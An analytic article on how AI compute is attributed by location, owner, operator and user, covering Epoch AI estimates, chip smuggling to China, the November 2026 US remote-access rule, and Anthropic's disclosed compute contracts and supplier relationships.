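AI labs' compute can't grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their combined share by a third each year would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute could keep growing quickly only if chip production sped up.

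## Counting compute by country

The five labs in Epoch AI's usage data are all American, but some of the chips they use are in other countries. A chip's owner, operator and user can all be based outside the country where it is located, so a count by country also needs a rule for attributing chips.

### Four tests of a chip's nationality

Researchers can count a chip in the country where it is located or in the country where its owner, operator or user is based. The chips at Stargate Abilene count toward the United States under all four methods. The methods are more likely to give different results when a cloud company builds in one country for customers in another.

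Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, did this in Southeast Asia. It supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). For one of its Malaysian data centers, the tests give three different answers:

| Test | Country | Reason |
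|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | The servers are there |
| Owner's base | Singapore | Megaspeed has its headquarters there |
| Operator's base | Singapore | Megaspeed provides the cloud service, though a landlord may run the building |
| User's base | China | Megaspeed's customers are Chinese companies |

In late 2025 Nvidia found that Megaspeed had hardware equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at its sites. That is about 190,000 H100e, at roughly 2.2 H100e per GPU, the ratio Epoch AI uses for other Megaspeed chips. Which country this compute is counted under depends on the test used.

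The owner's base can itself be ambiguous. Alibaba Cloud has six data centers in Malaysia, and a local subsidiary that owned the chips in them would be Malaysian by registration but Chinese by its parent company. American export rules look at the headquarters of both the company and its ultimate parent. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries therefore could not freely buy advanced chips even before this year's changes, as Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

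### Epoch AI's China category

Epoch AI's ownership data assigns compute to the country where its owner is based. "China" here means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese state. In the first release of the data, these companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI infers most of these purchases from the type of chip. It assigns to China the Nvidia and AMD models designed to comply with American export controls, all of Huawei's Ascend chips, and 10% to 20% of the Nvidia A100s sold before the controls began in 2022. If a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary bought other models, those chips could be counted under "Other".

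Chinese companies have officially bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips since 2022. More than half of that capacity came from the H20. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s at about $12,200 each, which is nearly 1.5 million chips, but these count as only 220,000 H100e because the H20 is so slow by this measure. Counting chips instead of H100e would give China a much larger share.

The data has no category for the United States, but the American owners it lists (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) own about 78% of the world's AI compute. Including American companies in "Other" would raise that figure. Some American-owned chips are abroad, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many. It thinks most Chinese-owned chips are in China.

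### Smuggled chips

The first release left out chips that reached China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI (2026) added them on April 30 as a separate category. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China may therefore have received more Nvidia compute through smuggling than through official sales.

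The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and press investigations. Two cases account for almost 90% of that capacity. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Nvidia found about 50,000 fewer GPUs at Megaspeed's sites than Megaspeed had imported.

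Epoch AI discounts these cases because many of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales up the result, assuming that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e. The detection rate is largely a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. With the same evidence, the estimate would be eight times as high at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

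Epoch AI's other calculation multiplies the number of sellers on the black market in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

The two results are close but not fully independent. Some cases appear in both, and Epoch AI based much of the market calculation on earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

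Adding smuggled chips to China's total doesn't change the world total, because Nvidia's sales already include them. Epoch AI assumes the smuggled chips did not come from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they should be subtracted from "Other".

### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries aren't in either China category. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the provider, and these chips aren't smuggled because they never enter China.

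The Shanghai startup INF Tech, for example, reportedly rented about 2,300 Nvidia GPUs in Indonesia. An Indonesian operator bought the 32 racks of GPUs only after finding INF Tech as a customer, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Telepolis describes in *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. Epoch AI's rules would assign this compute, roughly 5,800 H100e, to the Indonesian company, in the "Other" category. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly also trained models on Nvidia chips in rented Southeast Asian data centers.

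The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that about three quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

Applying the 24% to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 gives a rough idea of how much the test matters:

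| What counts as Chinese | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made | about 1.15 million | just over 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | about 1.8 million | about 9% |
| The same, plus capacity rented abroad | about 2.4 million | about 12% |

The second row is close to a count by location, and the third is close to a count by user. The third row is the least certain because it applies a forecast for 2026 to the previous year's fleet. Across the full range of smuggling estimates, the second row could be from 7% to 14%.

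### The American rules on remote access

Until recently, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips that they could not buy. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any country for an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new policy on remote access as a significant shift from that guidance.

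The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It combines three of the four tests:

- **Location.** Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.
- **Owner's base.** Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. The older restrictions on sales to Chinese companies remain.
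- **User's base.** Exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

Operators have new duties wherever they are based. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get a license. Data centers that already served such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

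"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. This threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Five racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs would exceed the threshold, and INF Tech's 32 racks have almost eight times the threshold capacity. Chips split among several sites are still counted together if the sites work as one system.

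The rule also covers indirect access, so a license may be necessary if a customer from a third country trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Capacity used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt. A Chinese company could therefore rent a large cluster to recommend videos, but its provider would need a license before the company trained a chatbot there.

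The legality of the earlier rentals is disputed. The Bureau now says the words "for an entity" always covered both chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf and data centers where Chinese companies remotely used more than half of the computing power. On that reading, the INF Tech deal probably needed a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable".

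The Bureau's earlier guidance supports the critics, and so does its backing of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. The bill would have been less necessary if the Bureau already had that authority. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

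If a data center in Malaysia loses its Chinese customers, the count of chips by user changes, but the counts by location and owner stay the same. The rule could also make such counts easier for the American government. The monthly reports must list the number of chips, their destination, the companies involved and their ultimate parents, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Outside researchers would benefit only if the Bureau published totals.

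### Who operates data centers outside the United States

American companies run a large share of the data centers in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries, using public information. The researchers searched for projects in each country with an AI search tool and other sources, and checked the results by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud services.

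Few projects disclose their number of chips, so the researchers weighted each one by its reported investment. A $10 billion campus therefore counts as much as a hundred projects worth $100 million each. The weighting makes a big difference, because American companies tend to run the larger projects:

| Operator's base | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
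| China | 8% | 5% |
| The host country, other than China | 10% | 11% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | about 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% |

The biggest limitation is the large category of projects whose operator is unknown. If American companies ran none of those projects, their share of investment would stay at 48%, and if they ran all of them, it would be 84%. Among projects with a known operator, their share is 75%. The reported 53% share for all foreign operators includes Chinese companies' data centers in China. Without those, it is about 49%.

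Investment is also a loose proxy for AI compute, because a dollar spent on an ordinary data center counts as much as a dollar spent on AI chips, and some planned projects may never open. The data ends in the third quarter of 2024 and covers China poorly.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

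The American government could claim some authority over roughly 76% of the world's capacity, because the data centers are either on American soil or run by American companies. The 54% comes from a study of hyperscale data centers in general, so the result for AI chips could be quite different.

Operators matter for regulation because a government can claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. The United States could require American operators to keep records, check what AI companies report about their computing, or enforce limits on it. These requirements would apply even to chips exported years ago. When the study came out, export controls applied mainly to new shipments. The November rule also covers some installed chips, including those with foreign operators, because they contain American technology.

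A claim to jurisdiction does not guarantee control, though, because the host country can make its own claim. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate. A local data center gives the host country less independence from American law if an American company runs it.

### AI supercomputers by country and sector

An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), counted compute by location, using data on about 500 large AI systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of these systems' combined performance and China about 15%. Companies' share had risen from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80%, while the share of governments and universities had fallen from about 60% to 15%.

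The dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single system can noticeably change the results. Colossus accounted for 200,000 of the 850,000 H100e recorded in the United States. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but the researchers are unsure whether it really did. They have more confidence in the recent country shares, which they checked against other data, and in the shift to private ownership. Companies publish less about their systems than governments do, so the true private share may be higher.

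The gap between the countries also depends on the unit of measurement. The American systems were about 4.8 times as fast as the Chinese ones in 16-bit operations, but had 7.7 times as much capacity in H100e. This is probably because more of the Chinese systems used older chips, which don't get the H100's boost in speed from 8-bit operations.

China's share is 15% here and 5% in Epoch AI's ownership data. The two figures differ in date, coverage, unit and the rule for assigning compute to a country, so they don't show that China's share fell by two thirds.

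### "Sovereign AI" projects

Nvidia says its sales to government-backed "sovereign AI" projects come mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI considers "sovereign AI" a marketing term without a clear definition. The term describes a project's national purpose and doesn't identify its legal owner.

Governments usually promote or subsidize these projects rather than buying the chips, so companies own most of them. Cost is probably one reason. The hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion by early 2025, while the most expensive government systems in Pilz and colleagues' data cost about $600 million each. Companies can also recover some of the cost by renting out the capacity.

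Pilz and colleagues label a private system "public/private" if a government provided more than 25% of the money. Epoch AI would attribute the same chips to the company that owns them, however large the subsidy.

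## What owners, tenants and lenders can each control

The company that owns a chip often can't decide what the chip does or who uses it next year. Control consists of several powers, which contracts divide among owners, operators, tenants and lenders. The best public evidence on that division is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the lab filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public.

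### Six powers over a chip

| Power | Who usually holds it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the chips run | Tenant | Models sold through a cloud company may run on chips the lab can't redirect |
| Moving the chips to another customer | Owner, when the contract allows it | A financing company with a single tenant can't do so while the tenant pays |
| Cutting off access | Operator, physically; owner, by contract | Lenders or a guarantor may gain the right after a default |
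| Changing the price | Owner, at renewal | Either side can demand a new price if it is free to leave |
| Inspecting use | Operator and cloud company, in part | A tenant that runs its own servers reveals less |
| Deciding what happens when the contract ends | Owner | A guarantor or lender, if the tenant defaults |

Anthropic chooses its own workloads. According to Tom's Hardware, it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". UA.News reports that the company's software distributes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic can therefore presumably switch a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a new model without a supplier's permission. The software also makes Anthropic less vulnerable to any one supplier, because work that runs on several types of chip is easier to move.

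An operator can easily cut off a tenant physically, because its staff run the power, cooling and network. A contract can only make doing so expensive. In May 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. SpaceX will soon be able to end its agreements with Anthropic anyway, but only on 90 days' notice, which would give Anthropic time to move its work that an immediate shutdown would not.

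A party that can end a contract can use that right to renegotiate the price. From early 2027, SpaceX could give notice and offer Anthropic the same chips at a higher price, and Anthropic could give notice and ask for a lower price if cheaper chips were available elsewhere. Longer contracts postpone that negotiation.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it paid under its long contracts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). SpaceX earned about the same amount from Anthropic that quarter, so most of the short-term compute may have come from SpaceX.

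There is less public evidence about the power to inspect what customers run than about the other powers. A cloud company has to know how many chips a customer rents and for how long so it can bill them. It doesn't need to know what the programs do, and how much it could find out depends on the service. A company that hosts a finished model for a lab can learn more about the model's customers than a company that rents out bare servers.

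When a contract ends, the owner normally decides who gets the chips next. That right is worth less if few other companies can use them. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA said that TPUs are riskier to rent out again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer users have software that runs on them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Lenders who took back a TPU rack after a default might therefore depend on Google or a few large labs to rent it.

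### Anthropic's five largest suppliers

By September 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The five largest suppliers account for well over half of that total. The table's figures come from the public prospectus and its November 2 amendment, which raised Google's minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Press reports from September, based on a confidential draft, gave lower figures for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

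| Supplier | Term | Amount | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110 billion | $11 billion | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to May 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | $6.8 billion | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
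| Broadcom (equipment leases) | Five years per lease | About $161.2 billion, plus interest | $32 billion | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The amounts aren't directly comparable because Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's are minimums, while SpaceX's is a maximum that assumes neither side leaves early. Payments will also start low and rise as chips arrive, which the yearly averages don't show.

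Under its contract with Amazon, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 or pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. If it had used only $80 billion of services by then, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion and get no computing for it. This minimum protects Amazon's revenue but doesn't by itself entitle Anthropic to particular chips or to today's prices.

In the September draft, neither party could cancel the Broadcom leases except in a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. That gives Anthropic less flexibility than a cloud contract, but it also means that no one, including the financing companies that own some of the racks, can take the racks away while Anthropic pays.

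SpaceX's agreements are the least secure and, once SpaceX has delivered everything, the most expensive per year. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX more in a year than its average yearly minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts would end around late April and late June 2027 if either side gave notice as soon as the initial periods ended. Even seven months at the full rate, from December through June, would cost about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the headline total of up to $120.5 billion.

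In early November, an unconfirmed summary of an analysts' meeting suggested that Anthropic wouldn't stay beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae. Neither company is known to have given notice.

SpaceX would lose a lot of money if it took the capacity back for its own use. It now makes more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. That is plausible at the full contract rates. The two customers would pay about $12 billion a quarter, and SpaceX earned about $9.5 billion from everyone except Anthropic in the third quarter, before Google's contract began:

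$12 billion ÷ ($12 billion + $9.5 billion) ≈ 56%

Anthropic would also find it hard to leave. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Either company can end the arrangement on short notice, but SpaceX would need another customer for that much capacity, and Anthropic would need another supplier in a market where Anthropic says demand exceeds supply.

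Smaller suppliers have accepted terms that depend on delivery. The neocloud Nscale has a contract worth up to $44.6 billion, but it can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, according to Tom's Hardware. Either Anthropic or Lambda, another neocloud, can end $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion contract if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24%, depend on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, Infobae reports. That total presumably includes most of the $120.5 billion committed to SpaceX.

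### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, sell its Claude models to their own cloud customers and develop competing models. Google and Amazon are also among its largest investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that relying on such companies "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

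One risk is that these companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a related warning that they might put their own products first when setting prices or allocating computing capacity. Anthropic doesn't claim in these passages that any of them has done so. A supplier can also limit a competitor without breaking existing contracts, by declining to sign new ones. According to a Wall Street Journal account of an earlier draft, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, the three had been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic needed.

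The cloud companies also control much of Anthropic's access to customers. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. If Anthropic fell out with one of them, it could lose sales as well as access to chips.

The investments themselves give Google and Amazon little formal power over Anthropic. Amazon can own at most 12% of the company and has no votes, board seat or board observer, according to Mint. Google's shares don't carry votes either. Anthropic's founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to the newsletter thezvi.

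Suppliers gain more influence from the terms of their financing than from their shares. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. UA.News reports that Google and AMD also link some of their funding to leases or the installation of their equipment, and that Anthropic has said raising money from the public could give it more freedom to choose its hardware. An investor can therefore affect which chips a lab buys without having any right to control the chips the lab already uses.

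Anthropic has begun to reduce its dependence on these companies through its Anthropic Direct program. Partners provide the land, power and data center operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. This can remove a competitor from its supply chain, but Anthropic still has to deal with landlords, operators and lenders.

### The Federal Trade Commission's findings

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal power to demand internal documents from all five companies, so its staff had seen contracts that outside researchers hadn't.

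The staff found that the cloud companies had several kinds of rights:

- Significant equity in the labs, and in some cases a share of their revenue.
- Some rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to be the lab's exclusive supplier or distributor.
- Commitments from the labs to spend a large part of the money invested in them on the investor's own cloud services.
- Access to sensitive technical and business information about the labs.

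These rights varied between partnerships. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers and could limit other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers. They didn't find that any of the companies had broken the law.

Exclusivity has weakened since then. Microsoft gave up its exclusive role as OpenAI's cloud supplier in January 2025 but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, which it gave up in October 2025. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now rent from several other companies.

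Anthropic's spending commitments to Amazon and Google are now much larger than their investments in it. Amazon has invested between $13 billion and $18 billion, depending on the press account, and Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has invested about $23 billion, and Anthropic must spend more than five times that with Google. A lab that spends an investor's money on the investor's cloud returns part of the investment, but a lab that commits to spend six times the investment has to find most of the money elsewhere. The commitment therefore now ties the lab to its supplier more tightly than the original investment did.

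The FTC's concern about information also applies to the current contracts, as Anthropic's warning shows. Using more suppliers reduces the harm any one of them can do by withholding chips, but each can still learn just as much, and more competitors may know something about Anthropic's plans.

### Which companies the rules address

A government that wants to know who has a lot of AI compute, or what they do with it, can require reports from the owner of the chips, the cloud company or the developer of the model. The United States has tried all three. The laws now in force in Europe and California mostly apply to developers.

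| Rule | Whom it addresses | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, cluster reporting | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 | US cloud companies | Foreign customers, with extra reports on large training runs | Not final when Trump revoked the 2023 order |
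| California's SB 1047 | Developers and operators of large clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Providers of models | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Took effect in January 2026 |

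The first three rules were, or would have been, based on computing capacity in operations per second or on who rented it. The last two count the total operations used for a model.

#### Owners of clusters

The 2023 order told companies to report each large cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Its threshold equals about 50,000 H100s:

10²⁰ operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100) ≈ 50,500 H100s

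This threshold is based on the H100's 8-bit speed. The order didn't specify a number format, and at the 16-bit speed the threshold would be about 101,000 H100s. Colossus 1, with about 276,000 H100e, exceeds both thresholds.

If the order were still in force, SpaceX would have to report Colossus 1 because it owns the site. Anthropic uses the whole site, but it's unclear whether a customer who buys a cloud service "possesses" the machines. The word "acquire" would probably cover the company that buys Anthropic's TPU racks. A register based on those reports would have resembled Epoch AI's ownership data, except that companies would have had to supply the numbers.

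The order separately required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A government with both sets of reports could have checked the models a lab reported against the clusters available to that lab.

#### Cloud companies

Proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers are modeled on "know your customer" rules in banking, which require a bank to check who opens an account. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based partly on a January 2021 executive order, which stayed in effect when Trump revoked the 2023 order.

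SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring an operator to identify any customer, American or foreign, that rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. It would also have required the operator to keep its physical ability to shut that customer's computing down.

The American export rule of November 2026 in effect requires operators to identify Chinese customers, because an operator can't tell whether it needs a license unless it knows who uses its chips. The rule doesn't require operators to identify an American lab or report what the lab trains.

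#### Developers

The European and Californian thresholds apply whoever owns the chips. The operations in a training run depend on the number of chips, their speed, how well the developer uses them and for how long:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 H100s for 30 days and achieves 40% of their peak 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second:

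100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations

The lab owns no chips, but its model is slightly above California's threshold and about ten times Europe's. The chips' owner has no duties under either threshold unless it also develops such a model. SpaceX has to consider these laws because it trains the Grok models, not because Anthropic runs Claude at Colossus.

In the EU, the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A lab that rents its chips needs help from the companies that run the data centers to meet this last duty, so it may write the duty into its contracts with them.

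California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their largest models and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, well above that threshold.

Neither law would produce a list of who owns large clusters. European providers must document the computing used to train a model, which can help a regulator check the threshold, but a company that only rented out its chips could own a million of them and report nothing. Regulating developers makes sense if the danger comes from models, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know who could train a dangerous model next year.

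### Lasting ownership and long contracts

Those who treat ownership as the best measure of power argue that owners keep their assets after tenants leave. When Amazon's agreement with Anthropic ends in 2036, Amazon will still have its data centers, power connections and chip designers. Few of the chips now at its Rainier campus are likely to be worth running by then, and Amazon will have chosen their replacements. On this view, Anthropic is paying to use a fleet of chips that makes Amazon stronger.

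The opposing argument is that the chips themselves don't stay important for long. If the world's computing capacity grows by a constant factor each year, a fleet's share of the total shrinks as follows:

later share ÷ original share = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(years)

If the world's compute keeps growing about 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, a fleet that makes up 5% of it today would make up about 4% after three months but only 0.04% after five years. Growth can't continue at that rate forever, but even at 1.5-fold a year the fleet's share would fall below 1% in five years. An owner that leases out its chips for five years therefore gets them back after most of the period when they made up a significant share of the world's compute.

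By that test, SpaceX keeps real control over the chips it rents to Anthropic, because it could get them back while they are still a significant share of the world's compute. The financing companies behind the Broadcom leases keep very little control, and Amazon is in between.

A tenant keeps control of its compute only as long as it can pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that most of Anthropic's compute commitments are fixed, while its own customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that overestimating growth by a single year could bankrupt the company, according to Hindustan Times. That isn't an immediate danger, because Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit on September 30, about twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due in the following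 year. But if it did default, Broadcom and the lenders would gain new powers over the leased racks.

I think long, non-cancelable contracts give tenants control of existing chips, and that counting chips by user is the better way to tell who can train a large model this year. Ownership is a better guide to who can expand or change the fleet later, especially when the owner also designs the chips and controls the sites. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, but the payments depend on how much capacity Google and other suppliers make available.
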